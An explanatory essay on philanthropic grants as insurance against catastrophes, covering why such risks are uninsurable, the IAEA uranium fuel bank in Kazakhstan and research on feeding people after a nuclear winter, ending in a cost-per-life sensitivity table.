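# Philanthropic funding as insurance against catastrophic technology risks

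## What insurance means for a philanthropist

Insurance-style funding is money that a donor spends now on something that is useful mainly if a catastrophe threatens or happens. Examples include a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose usual supplier fails to deliver, research into feeding people after a nuclear war has darkened the sky, and work on a vaccine before an outbreak. The technological catastrophes in question are nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, and an AI system that its makers can no longer control. Donors and their advisers call such grants insurance or hedges, but they use both words loosely, and a grant that is a hedge in one sense may not be one in another.

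### Why nobody sells the policy

Ordinary insurance works by pooling. An insurer collects premiums from many people whose losses are unrelated, and pays policyholders after they suffer a loss. Suppose it covers 10,000 households, each with a 1% chance every year of a fire that costs $100,000. The insurer should expect about 100 fires a year and $10 million in claims, or $1,000 per household. Because the fires are independent, the yearly number is usually close to 100, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 10. A premium of $1,300 per household, before running costs, is therefore enough to cover claims in nearly every year.

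Now suppose that the same households face a single hazard that strikes all of them or none. Each still has a 1% chance of losing 100, so the expected loss per household is still 1.0. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes 1,000,000 in the other, which could be the first year. That payout equals a century of premiums at 1.0 per household. Signing up more customers does not help, because claims grow as fast as premiums.

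COVID-19 came close to this second situation. *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (Schanz, Eling and colleagues, 2020) compares the roughly $30 billion that insurers worldwide collect each year for business interruption (cover for income lost while a firm cannot trade) with a projected fall of $4.5 trillion in world output for 2020. Insurers would need 150 years of those premiums to cover that loss. The study was published by the Geneva Association, whose members are chief executives of insurance companies and gain if governments pay instead. Lost output is also a crude proxy for what businesses lost, as the study acknowledges. But even if only a tenth of the lost output had been insurable, covering it would have taken 15 years of premiums.

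Schanz and colleagues apply nine conditions from the insurance theorist Berliner. A risk that fails any one of them is uninsurable for a commercial insurer. Two of the conditions are that losses must be random and independent, and that the largest possible loss must leave the insurer solvent. Business losses in a pandemic fail both, as does war, which most policies exclude. Terrorist attacks and natural disasters can also cause large losses, but they are insurable because they hit a limited number of policyholders at a time and insurers spread the losses around the globe. Even pandemic deaths are insurable, because insurers have long mortality records and an insurer that pays out early on life policies pays less on annuities, which are incomes that stop at death. A pathogen much deadlier than COVID-19 might make those deaths uninsurable.

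Insurers have begun to retreat from AI risks, starting with ordinary liability for losses well short of catastrophe. This year the body that writes the American industry's standard forms introduced an optional exclusion for losses arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers are interested in using it and two related exclusions. One remedy, proposed in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that hit many firms at once.

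Governments already back insurers in this way for terrorism and nuclear power. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes extending this to AI developers, who would pay a compulsory fee scaled to expert estimates of the risk. Trout notes that even a government could not pay out after an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The scheme could help with such catastrophes only beforehand, by making dangerous projects more expensive and using the fees to help fund safety research.

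### What money cannot replace

A payment after a loss also helps only if there is something to buy with it. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, studied things for which the market offers no equivalent, such as good health or the life of a child. Insurance moves money from the situation without the loss to the situation with it. At a fair price, a sensible buyer keeps moving money until another dollar would do as much good in either situation. If *U*ₐ is the value of wealth to someone who has lost the thing and *U*ᵦ its value to someone who has kept it, the buyer equalises the slopes of the two curves, *U*ₐ′ = *U*ᵦ′, but their levels may still differ. When the loss is an ordinary car, the levels are equal too, because the payment buys another car and the owner is no worse off. When the loss is a child, the levels remain unequal, and Cook and Graham show that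 even a cautious person will then typically buy less than full cover at a fair price, and may buy none.

In the extreme case of extinction, nobody is left to spend the money, so the right payout is zero. If a catastrophe leaves survivors, the payout would be a claim on a wrecked economy.

Cook and Graham also discuss an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser that bears on what a donor should do instead. Suppose that a town without fire insurance has one fire a year, which does $10,000 of damage. Paying $12,000 a year for the use of an engine that would prevent the damage may still make sense. If the townspeople could pool the risk cheaply, the engine would be worth only the roughly $10,000 it saves them. Without a pool, each of them faces the chance of ruin alone and will pay extra to avoid it. So when insurance is unavailable, preparation can be worth more than the average loss it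 prevents, at least to people who dislike risk.

A philanthropist who wants insurance against a global catastrophe has to pay for preparation. The premium is the grant itself and the good that the same money would otherwise have done. The return, if there is one, is a working vaccine or a crop that grows in the cold, rather than a cash payout. Pandemic bonds come closest to an exception, because they release cash when an outbreak passes thresholds fixed in advance.

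### Making a loss smaller and making it less likely

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) gave economists their terms for these choices. Market insurance is ordinary insurance, which compensates for a loss without changing the accident itself. Self-insurance is any step that reduces the size of a loss, and self-protection is any step that makes a loss less likely. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) applies the terms to health. Catching an illness early is self-insurance, diet and exercise are self-protection, and some measures are both.

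A 1% chance of a loss of 100 shows how the last two combine.

| Step taken | Chance | Size of loss | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| Cut the chance by a tenth | 0.9% | 100 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Cut the loss by a tenth | 1% | 90 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Do both | 0.9% | 90 | 0.81 | 8.5 |

Either step alone takes 0.1 off the expected loss. If a donor funds both, the second takes off only 0.09, because the remaining risk is already smaller. On their own, the two steps reduce the expected loss equally but leave different spreads of outcomes, and Ehrlich and Yin point out that a risk-averse person therefore gains more from reducing the size of the loss. A donor who counts only expected lives saved gains nothing extra from doing so. Cost will usually matter more than either consideration, since cutting the chance of nuclear war by a tenth and cutting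 the deaths it would cause by a tenth are unlikely to require the same funding.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the work into three layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts, response lowers the chance that it then grows to a global scale, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Write *c* for the probability that a danger gets past prevention, *g* for the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* for the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is the product:

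*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

With invented values of 10%, 50% and 2%, *p* is 0.1%. Cutting *g* from 50% to 25% halves *p*, as does cutting *e* from 2% to 1%. A grant's effect on *p* depends on the proportion by which it cuts a layer's failure rate, and funding a layer that is nearly certain to fail may be a poor use of money. Hardly anything could keep the damage local after a large asteroid strike, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food. Their formula leaves out interactions between layers, though they note that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the research that would have made the disease survivable. They also argue that a large enough budget should be split across all three layers, a claim that needs to be tested separately.

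The two sets of terms overlap but don't match exactly. Prevention is always self-protection. A food stockpile is self-insurance for a donor who counts deaths, because it reduces the loss, but self-protection for a donor who counts only extinction, because it lowers the probability *e*. Two people who disagree about the value of a resilience grant may therefore be counting different losses.

Protection against a loss can also defeat its purpose by making people less careful to avoid that loss, a tendency called moral hazard. In a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, Ehrlich and Becker expected moral hazard when an insurer cannot observe its customers' precautions. If the insurer can observe them and lowers the premium in return, insurance may encourage care.

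Countries can seldom buy insurance, but Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, find a version of the problem there too. They imagine an island that floods every second year. Dikes 6 feet tall reduce this to one year in six, and dikes 15 feet tall to one year in eleven. The islanders can also store food in dry years. To have a given amount ready for the flood, they must save a fifth of it each dry year with the low dikes but only a tenth with the high ones. The problem can arise when one ministry runs the dikes and another the stockpile. If the stockpile covers the whole loss, a flood year is no worse than a dry one, so a dike ministry that ignores the burden of stockpiling has no reason to build, and spending on prevention in the model falls to zero.

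Ihori and McGuire call this self-inflicted moral hazard. The result is theoretical and rests on strong assumptions, especially that a stockpile can fully repair the damage, which nobody would claim for a nuclear war. The split between ministries is easier to believe, and a foundation with separate programmes for prevention and response could have the same split.

### Four practices under one name

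A hedge is a grant or asset that does better when the feared outcome gets worse or when the main plan fails. A funder can identify one by its pay-off state, the situation in which it is worth most. Nay (2022), in *Climate-Contingent Finance*, gives the example of a city that builds its infrastructure to withstand extreme climate change. The extra protection is worth little if the change is mild and a great deal if it is severe. Nay proposes that investors who stand to lose from severe change finance the work, and that the city repay them more the worse the climate turns out. This reduces the city's risk from building too much, and the investors collect when they most need the money. The arrangement works only if the city can still pay in the severe case, which is a fair assumption for sea-level rise but a strained one for the large asteroids and supervolcanoes to which Nay would extend the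 method.

Fundraisers use the idea of insurance less exactly. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Systemic Climate Risks are Underpriced and Underresearched* (2025), an appeal to climate donors, recommends that they spend 1–2% of their budgets on research into breakdowns in the climate system, as an "insurance premium". It also describes this spending as a hedge, as portfolio insurance and as a set of small, uncorrelated bets. Some of the work, such as emergency options for the melting Arctic, would be worth most in a crisis. But other grants would protect a donor's remaining grants by preventing a collapse, whereas a hedge gains value once a collapse happens. Such grants may still be excellent. The organisation does not explain how it arrived at 1–2%, and a donor cannot tell from the figure how much cover the money buys.

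Funders use the word "hedging" for at least four practices, each of which is most useful in different circumstances. One is limiting the damage if prevention fails. Examples include research on food after a nuclear winter, vaccines prepared in advance, grants made specifically in case prevention fails, and funding for resilience to AI. These provide most of their benefit after something has gone wrong.

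Funding a backup to the main approach is different, because the main approach can fail long before any catastrophe. The nuclear fuel bank is a backup to the ordinary fuel market, and alternative lines of AI safety research are backups to the methods that most of the field relies on.

Worldview diversification means dividing the budget among several plausible sets of moral and empirical assumptions. It guards against the possibility that the donor is wrong about what matters, and it could prove useful even in a century without disasters.

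Mission hedging is the most literal of the four. The donor holds investments that gain value when the problem gets worse, so that they have more to give when it is needed. For example, an endowment might buy shares in the industry creating the risk.

Diversification means spreading money over several options, and it is a hedge only if they do not fail together. Suppose that the 1% chance of catastrophe in the table consists of ten equally likely routes. One grant closes a route entirely, and another repairs all the damage from a route. The expected loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8 if the grants cover different routes, but only to 0.9 if they cover the same one, because the second grant then adds no protection. Options can fail together for mundane reasons. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

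Three questions apply to every grant of this kind. The first is in what situation the grant would help. The answer needs to be specific, because a reserve that helps in a trade dispute may be useless in a war. The second is whether it would still work in that situation, with whatever staff, transport, markets and governments remained. The third is what would have happened without the grant, which determines its counterfactual effect and is the hardest to establish. A donor who has paid for decades to protect against a disaster that never came cannot learn much from its absence, but can at least find out whether a government or another foundation would have paid anyway.

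## The nuclear fuel bank

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in eastern Kazakhstan. It will sell this uranium to countries that need reactor fuel and cannot get it anywhere else. The reserve goes back to 2006, when the American investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million towards it through the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear, biological and chemical dangers.

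The reserve protects two parties against different losses. It gives a country with reactors a backup to the ordinary fuel market, which helps protect it against an idle power station. Buffett was concerned about the spread of nuclear weapons. For him, the reserve succeeds whenever a government buys fuel abroad instead of building a plant that could also make bomb material, even if no uranium ever leaves the warehouse. This is a form of prevention that acts much earlier than grants for limiting a nuclear war or research on feeding people after a nuclear winter.

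### From reactor fuel to weapons material

Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235 and a weapon typically needs about 90%, so both depend on enrichment plants, which remove uranium-238. If a plant wasted no uranium-235, then for every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium it would have to remove about 860 of the 993 uranium-238 atoms to reach 5%, and only about 132 more to reach 90%. Real plants do waste some uranium-235, but by the industry's usual measure of effort, making reactor fuel still takes roughly 70% of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium. The same kind of centrifuges can do the rest.

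A government may build a uranium enrichment plant without wanting weapons. Few countries sell enriched uranium, and a supplier might stop deliveries over an unrelated dispute. Making fuel at home removes that risk, but it is very expensive and brings the country much closer to a bomb. A later government may then build one, or a neighbour may respond with its own enrichment plant. NTI's *International IAEA LEU Bank* (LEU stands for low-enriched uranium) cites an IAEA estimate that about 30 countries are interested in building a first nuclear power station. Each would have to choose between buying fuel and making it.

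A guaranteed reserve should make countries more likely to buy fuel than to enrich uranium themselves. If a supplier cuts a country off for political reasons, the country can still get fuel from an international body that is not involved in the dispute.

### A pledge with two conditions

Diplomats had discussed shared fuel supplies for decades, and by 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was pressing for them. According to NTI's own history of the project, *The IAEA LEU Bank*, Buffett had told his friend Sam Nunn, the former US senator who co-chaired NTI, not to be afraid to bring him "a big idea". Nunn brought him a plan for a reserve that would cost about $150 million to open, and announced the offer in Vienna in September 2006.

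Buffett would pay a third of the cost if, within two years, IAEA member states contributed another $100 million, or uranium worth as much, and the IAEA approved the reserve. In a statement published by Rediff (2006), he called the reserve "inherently a governmental responsibility", and NTI recalls that he wanted governments to show tangible support.

The United States pledged first, with $50 million in December 2007. Norway then pledged $5 million, the United Arab Emirates $10 million and the European Union up to €24.4 million, or about $32 million according to *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*, a feature in the Arabic newspaper Al Bayan. These pledges came to roughly $97 million, just short of the target, and Kuwait closed the gap with $10 million in March 2009. NTI's *Warren E. Buffett* puts the total at that point, including Buffett's share, at about $157 million, which matches the sum of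 the separate pledges. The IAEA usually gives the rounder figure of $150 million.

Because the match was all or nothing, Buffett would have owed nothing if governments had stopped at $99 million. Each early donor therefore had a reason to recruit others, and Kuwait's $10 million met the condition for $50 million more. NTI's negotiators, Charles Curtis and Corey Hinderstein, argued that without the deadline, governments would have felt no pressure to act and the early pledges would have gone unused. Buffett nevertheless granted three one-year extensions on evidence of progress. Extending a deadline this often weakens the threat behind it, though a funder who refuses may lose a project that is nearly ready.

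For every dollar from Buffett, governments pledged about $2.14. Not all of that is a gain if the United States would otherwise have spent its $50 million on securing nuclear material elsewhere, because the match then only moved money from one kind of prevention to another. Governments might also have acted without him. The evidence for his influence is mostly the timing, since decades of talk had produced no international reserve and the money arrived within two and a half years of his offer. ElBaradei said at the time that the pledge would "jump start" the initiative, according to Scoop's *UN Atomic Chief Calls For Multilateral Facility To Supply Enriched Uranium Fuel*. But Russia set up its own reserve with the IAEA's approval, so at least one government was willing to commit uranium independently.

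Raising the money took less time than setting up the bank. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the bank in December 2010, by 28 votes to none with six abstentions. Kazakhstan, the only country to volunteer as host, made its offer in 2011 and signed an agreement in 2015. The first uranium arrived in October 2019, thirteen years after the pledge. That is too long a wait for a donor who expects the danger to peak within a few years.

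### The stock and the terms of sale

The uranium sits in 60 cylinders at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that it would fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, the most common type, or refuel such a reactor three times. The world had around 440 power reactors in 2021. The bank can therefore help a country that has lost its supplier but, like an ordinary insurer, it could do very little if the whole market failed.

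To buy from the bank, a country must belong to the IAEA and must have lost its supply in exceptional circumstances, with no way to replace it on the market or from another government. It also needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets IAEA inspectors check all its nuclear material, and the IAEA will not sell while its Board is considering a safeguards problem in that country. The buyer may use the uranium only for reactor fuel, and may not enrich it further or pass it on without permission. It must also pay the IAEA the full cost of restocking, which keeps the bank full and limits moral hazard, because a country that neglects its own fuel contracts cannot count on subsidized fuel if they fail.

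The restocking rule has become expensive for any future buyer. *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025) records a purchase cost of €55.1 million for the uranium. At the market prices it gives for the end of 2024, the same stock would cost about €299 million. If the IAEA had held the €55.1 million in cash until an emergency, it could have bought less than a fifth of the reserve at those prices. The stock is therefore also a hedge in the strict sense, because it gains value when fuel is scarce.

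Running the bank cost the IAEA €674,000 in 2024, and the fund's investments earned €643,000. At the end of 2023, the fund held about €24 million besides the uranium, enough to cover more than 30 years of running costs at the 2024 rate. The full cost is higher because Kazakhstan paid for the building and covers storage in return for one euro a year.

Getting uranium out of the bank could be harder than paying for it. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the IAEA has negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China. The first delivery to the bank, from the French company Orano, travelled by lorry, ship and train through Russia and took more than four weeks. But Russia is one of the largest sellers of enriched uranium. If Russia had cut a country off, the replacement uranium would still have to cross Russia or China, and the same dispute could block that shipment too.

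The customer would then need a factory to turn the uranium into fuel assemblies. Some early critics wanted the bank to include one. Supporters replied that reactors take many types of fuel, so a stock of finished assemblies would be less flexible and cost more. Tariq Rauf, who coordinated the IAEA's work on fuel assurances until 2012, added that fabrication is not a proliferation-sensitive step. His point addresses Buffett's worry about weapons, but a country whose only fabricator is the firm that stopped deliveries might still be unable to use the bank's uranium.

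Nobody appears to have bought from the bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* quotes the Ulba plant as saying no country had requested the uranium since the bank opened, and the IAEA still held all 60 cylinders at the end of 2024. An IAEA team reviewed the bank's safety and security in September 2025 and was pleased with how it was working, according to Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025). However, the European Union expressed deep concern in June 2026 that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The bank has a separate fund, but a sale would also need inspectors and officials whom the IAEA pays from its main budget.

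### Whose decision would it change?

Buffett funded a single institution meant to remove one cause of risk, and he used his money to attract public funding. A strategy this narrow can reduce risk only by as much as that cause contributes. The bank helps with governments that would otherwise enrich uranium for fear of losing their fuel supply and that trust the IAEA's promise enough not to, and there may not be many of them.

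Commercial supply has been reliable. The price of enriched uranium rose more than fivefold between the bank's purchase and the end of 2024, but no country drew on the reserve. Buyers evidently paid more rather than going without. Supporters can accept this, because they designed the bank for political cut-offs rather than high prices, and the IAEA insists that it must not distort the market. Countries also have other backups: the Russian reserve at Angarsk, a British guarantee of enrichment services and a reserve in the United States. But a country that fears one of these three governments may not trust that government's backup. The IAEA's bank adds most for such a country, and very little for one on good terms with all three.

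Some governments feared the opposite, that they would lose the right to enrich if they accepted the bank. NTI's *International Fuel Bank* describes the original offer, which was for countries that had chosen foreign fuel and so had no enrichment plants. Hamad Alkaabi, the Emirati ambassador to the IAEA, thought early worries about having to renounce enrichment had left some mistrust. The IAEA said in January 2010 that a country could use the bank without giving up the right to develop its own fuel production. The plan might have met far more resistance in the Board without that assurance, but the assurance also weakened the bargain, because a country can now count on the reserve and still build an enrichment plant.

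A government that wants weapons is harder still to influence. In 2010 the IAEA was promoting a fuel bank as a way to dissuade countries such as Iran from enriching uranium, according to The Moscow Times' *UN to Start Uranium Bank* (2010), but Iran continued. By June 2026 the IAEA (2026) had been unable for a year to verify 440 kg of the country's highly enriched uranium. Iran is not a fair test of the bank, since its enrichment programme was already under way when Buffett made his offer. It would also have struggled to qualify as a customer, because the IAEA had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites there. A more general weakness is that the safeguards condition is likely to exclude countries in dispute over their nuclear programmes, which have the most reason to expect a cut-off. The IAEA could hardly drop the condition, since it would then be supplying fuel to governments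 it suspects.

Supporters make a smaller claim for such cases. Al Bayan reports that Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, thinks the bank makes it awkward for countries that want to enrich uranium to explain why they would pay for an expensive plant when they can get fuel without one. An unconvincing answer might alert other governments sooner, though it would not stop the plant. Anton Khlopkov, who heads a research centre on energy and security in Moscow, similarly says in Mehr News Agency's *ایجاد بانک اورانیوم توسط آژانس بین المللی انرژی اتمی* that the bank cannot guarantee that no new country will build enrichment plants, but it gives countries an incentive not to.

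The bank may yet matter to Iran in a way nobody planned. In 2026 Kazakhstan signalled that it would take Iran's highly enriched uranium as part of a deal with the United States, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Kazakhstan ready to store Irans enriched uranium*. The bank itself could not hold the material, and specialists cited by Al Bayan say storing it would need a separate legal framework, new facilities and new money. Hosting the bank has given Kazakhstan a working relationship with the IAEA, but the country gave up its nuclear arsenal long before the bank existed and might have made the same offer without it.

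### Judging a reserve that nobody uses

Laura Holgate, who worked on the proposal at NTI, said, "No one loses if the LEU is not used." NTI reasons that the bank has succeeded if a country decides against enrichment because it trusts the bank, even if the country then buys all its fuel commercially. Deposit insurance works the same way: savers who trust it do not rush to withdraw their money, so the insurer seldom has to pay. But the fuel would also go unused if no government took the bank into account, so unused fuel does not show that the bank has worked. If it had no influence, the donors would have lost the chance to spend $157 million on something else.

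The United Arab Emirates shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. NTI cited the country as an example because it was developing nuclear power with foreign fuel and had ruled out enrichment. But the Emirates had already chosen foreign fuel when they pledged their $10 million, more than ten years before the bank received any uranium. Alkaabi explained that the bank fitted principles already in his country's policy. The prospect of a reserve may have made the choice easier, but the country did not need a working reserve to make it.

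Counting new enrichment plants also provides only weak evidence of whether the bank works. Suppose that each of 30 interested countries has a 3% chance of building one over some period, and that the bank either halves this chance or has no effect. The probability that none of them builds a plant is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, if the bank has no effect, and 0.985³⁰, or about 64%, if it halves the chance. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely, and then saw no new plants, should be only 61% confident that the bank works. The 3% is invented, but with a lower figure, the absence of new plants would be even weaker evidence.

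Governments' decisions would be better evidence. Cabinet papers or parliamentary debates might show that a government dropped plans for enrichment and gave the reserve as a reason. Utilities might also hold smaller fuel stocks if they felt safer. The response to a real cut-off would be stronger evidence still. If an eligible country lost its supplier and did not turn to the bank, that would count heavily against the bank, while a prompt delivery would give other governments a reason to rely on it. A funder could also gather evidence without waiting for a crisis. For a tiny part of the $50 million, NTI could have paid independent researchers to ask energy officials in the candidate countries what would lead them to enrich, once in 2006 and again after the bank opened.

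## Research on feeding people after a nuclear winter

The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that David Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded in 2017, studies how people could eat if a nuclear war or another disaster ruined harvests around the world. Its donors are in effect paying for a plan, rather than for a physical stock like the fuel bank's. The plan is of little use in a normal year but could be worth a great deal in the first weeks after a catastrophe.

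Planning is attractive because storing food is so expensive. A person needs roughly 0.6 kg of grain a day to survive, so feeding 8 billion people for a year takes about 1.75 billion tonnes. At an assumed price of $250 a tonne, the grain alone would cost around $440 billion, and a nuclear winter could last several years. Buying that much grain would also raise food prices for the poor. By comparison, ALLFED's American charity spent about $1 million in 2024.

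ALLFED works almost entirely on resilience, the layer of defence (out of three) concerned with surviving after the event. It favours cheap projects, most costing between $30,000 and $140,000, and work that helps against several causes of lost harvests. ALLFED's *2025–2026 Organizational Strategy* lists nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that disable electrical equipment). Giving What We Can's *Alliance to Feed The Earth in Disasters (ALLFED)* adds bad weather in several farming regions at once, which ALLFED thinks has up to an 80% chance of happening this century.

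A donor who doubts that nuclear winter would happen may therefore still value the work. But the causes of food shortages don't all need the same remedy. Cold-tolerant crops don't help in a pandemic, which doesn't block sunlight but could leave too few people at work. For pandemics, ALLFED studies air filters and protective equipment for essential workers, so some of its breadth comes from running separate programmes.

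### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear weapon exploding over a city starts fires across a wide area. If they burn fiercely enough, the hot air carries soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. Sunlight warms the dark particles, which makes them rise further, and winds spread them around the globe. The soot blocks sunlight for years, which cools the surface and reduces rainfall.

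*Global Food Insecurity and Famine from Reduced Crop, Marine Fishery and Livestock Production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) models how six amounts of soot would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. Four of those amounts appear below in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes.

| Soot | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
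| 27 Tg | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The smaller wars are between India and Pakistan, and the largest is between the United States and Russia. In every case, hunger kills far more people than the explosions do, mostly in countries that no weapon hits. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food and that farmers keep growing the same crops in the same places. They also left out seaweed, sugar from plant fibre and protein grown from gas. Their estimates therefore don't include the responses that ALLFED proposes.

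The amount of soot is the least certain part of the case for nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, simulated a fire in a suburban area and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. If so, an India–Pakistan war would have little effect on the climate. Robock and two co-authors replied that the suburb contained too little fuel for a firestorm and that the simulation stopped too early. Wagman and colleagues (2020), at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, found that the outcome depended heavily on the amount of fuel.

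Evidence from real fires is mixed on whether smoke from burning cities would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. In 2017, smoke from Canadian wildfires reached the stratosphere and rose further as the sun heated it, as the theory predicts. But smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 mostly stayed low. No modern city has burned in a nuclear war, so a donor has to treat nuclear winter as a serious possibility of unknown probability.

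According to ALLFED, the worst case of 150 Tg of soot would cut the world's crop calories by about 80–90%. Its median estimate for a full-scale war between NATO and Russia is much lower, at about 30 Tg, and it expects yields to fall by about 35%. Shortages of fertiliser and other supplies would reduce yields by about another 20%. If that 20% applies to the yield remaining after the first loss, harvests would fall by 48% in total.

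A harvest with 52% of today's crop calories would be terrible, but it might not require new foods. Cassidy and colleagues (2013) estimate that people directly eat only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, with the rest going to animals and fuel. The smaller harvest would almost match what people eat directly now, provided that governments diverted animal feed to people and someone delivered it. ALLFED also studies how to redirect and distribute existing food. New foods matter most in severe cases, while distribution is the harder problem in milder ones.

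### What people would eat

Seaweed farming needs ropes, boats, seed stock and warm enough water. *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (Jehn et al., 2024) simulated seaweed growth and found that it would continue in tropical oceans. Farms could supply the equivalent of 45% of human food demand within 9 to 14 months, depending on how fast new ones could be built. Much of the harvest would have to become animal feed or fuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine to be people's main food. A later study by Hinge and colleagues, summarised by ALLFED (2025), tested the economics with 150 Tg of soot and also found an important role for seaweed as food and feed. Coastal communities already farm seaweed in large quantities, but nobody has tried to expand production nearly this fast.

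Moving crops needs less new equipment. Farmers would switch to potatoes, wheat or other hardy crops where it had become too cold for maize or rice. In a study also summarised by ALLFED, Blouin and colleagues used a crop model to estimate that such switches could roughly double food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. If the harvest had fallen to 10–20% of normal, doubling would restore it to 20–40%. That could save billions of lives but would still leave a large food shortage. The estimate assumes that the right seed reaches the right fields before planting and that farmers can grow unfamiliar crops.

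Factories can turn plant fibre into sugar by breaking down the cellulose in wood or straw, usually with enzymes. Several companies have done this on an industrial scale to make fuel. In an emergency, engineers would convert paper mills and breweries, which already have many of the tanks and pumps. They would also need enzymes, chemicals and electricity. The sugar would supply calories but no protein. If engineers had to work out the conversion during a famine, the food might come too late for many people, so there is a good case for building a pilot plant beforehand.

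Bacteria can also make protein from natural gas, or from hydrogen and carbon dioxide. This is the best tested of the industrial foods, since companies such as Calysta and Solar Foods already make it. Both companies took part in a 2025 workshop on food without agriculture (ALLFED, 2025). Production would be hard to scale up. A plant making 20,000 tonnes a year of a product that is 70% protein would meet the protein needs of about 770,000 people, at 50 g each a day, so supplying everyone would take more than 10,000 plants. Energy is also a constraint. When García Martínez and colleagues compared twelve ways of making food from carbon dioxide, only some turned more than 10% of the energy into food.

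A war could cause the cold and destroy the factories at the same time. Blouin and colleagues estimated in another study that a war between the United States and Russia might directly destroy only 3% of the world's industry, but that broken supply chains could cut output by 25%. Production of sugar and gas protein would then fail along with the farms it was meant to replace. Seaweed and hardy crops are more robust, though they still need boats, fuel and transport.

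ALLFED has looked at cruder methods for this case, such as ploughing with animals and running car engines on gas made from wood, and has converted a household oven into a wood-burning stove. But in November 2025 it was still seeking $100,000 to grow crops in a chamber that simulates a nuclear winter, and $200,000–600,000 for a field trial. Moving crops may be its most valuable idea, but the evidence for how well they would grow still comes mainly from models.

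### What it would cost to save a life

*Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, 2016) examines whether such research is worth funding. It models a 10% fall in world food production from any cause, a much milder disaster than a full nuclear winter. It estimates the chance of such a fall at about 1% a year and the expected deaths at about 500 million, mostly because poor people could no longer afford food.

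Reduced to its main steps, the calculation is:

cost per life saved = *C* ÷ (*p* × *T* × *D* × *f*)

Here *C* is the cost of preparing, *p* the yearly chance of the disaster, *T* the number of years the preparation stays useful, *D* the deaths without preparation, and *f* the share of those deaths it prevents. Denkenberger and Pearce gave the uncertain inputs wide ranges and had a computer draw thousands of combinations. Even at the upper end, the cost was $400 per life saved. Planning, research, development and training together would save between 1 million and 300 million lives on average, allowing for the chance that no disaster happens.

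A second model, from *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes Compared to Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), estimates the effect of resilience research on the long-run future. It estimates the chance of each agricultural catastrophe, how much of humanity's long-run potential it would destroy, and how much of that loss preparation would avoid. The paper then divides the result by the cost and compares this ratio with the same ratio for AI safety.

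With inputs from a survey of researchers on global catastrophes, the comparison gave about 86% confidence that the hundred-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods would do more good than money for AI safety. With one co-author's inputs, it gave 95%. For the next dollar spent at the time of the analysis, confidence was about 99% with either set of inputs, because early money usually does the most good.

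Those percentages measure how often resilient foods came out ahead in simulations that drew inputs from the chosen ranges. They do not account for the possibility that the ranges are all wrong in the same direction or that the model is badly designed. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues acknowledged that such uncertainty greatly reduced their overall confidence. Their inputs on AI also predate the rapid progress since 2022.

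### Less favourable inputs

The model for saving lives is easier to test. The example below keeps the model's 1% and 500 million, and the other starting values are illustrative round numbers. It splits *f* into three parts: whether governments follow the plan, whether an equally good plan would have existed anyway, and how many deaths the plan prevents when governments follow it. The starting cost is $10 per life saved. Each row changes only one input.

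| Input | Starting value | Less favourable value | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments follow the plan | 50% | 5% | $100 |
| Chance that no equally good plan would exist | 50% | 10% | $50 |
| Share of deaths prevented if they follow it | 40% | 20% | $20 |
| Chance of the disaster each year | 1% | 0.2% | $50 |
| Deaths without the plan | 500 million | 100 million | $50 |
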